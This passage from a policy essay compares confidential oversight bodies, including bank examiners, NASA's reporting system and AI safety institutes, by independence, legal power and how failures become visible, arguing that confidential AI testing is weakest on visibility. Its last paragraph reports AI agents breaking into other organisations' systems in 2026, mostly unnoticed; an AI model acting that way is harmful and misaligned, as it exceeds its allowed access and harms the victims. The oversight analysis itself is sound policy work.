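Keeping test results private did the least harm where an independent body held them, where someone had the legal power to act on them, and where the public could see the outcomes.

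| Body | Independent of those it examines? | Can it demand information? | How would outsiders notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Yes | Yes | A bank collapses |
| NASA's reporting system | Yes | No, it relies on volunteers | An aircraft crashes, and the NTSB reports why |
| The Pentagon's testing office | Of weapons buyers, but not of the defence secretary | Yes, within the Pentagon | Auditors or troops report faults |
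| AISI and CAISI | Of companies, though they need companies' consent | No | Somebody detects an incident and announces it |
| The EU's AI Office | Yes | Yes | Somebody detects an incident and announces it |

NASA's system shows that a body that works confidentially doesn't need legal power if another body has it. Pilots report to NASA because it can't punish them, and the FAA can still ground an unsafe aircraft. AISI also lacks legal power, but when it privately warns a company about a model, no British regulator has clear authority to stop the release.

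Even independent examiners with the power to force changes can fail to use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its examiners, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Depositors did not know about the warnings, which became public because the bank's collapse was impossible to hide and the Federal Reserve then published a review that criticised its own staff.

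The last condition would be the hardest to meet for AI. Bank failures and plane crashes are obvious, and they lead people to ask what officials knew. When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, most of the victims whose response is known did not notice the break-in. If a confidential tester had approved those models, nothing visible would have prompted anyone to check the tester's work.
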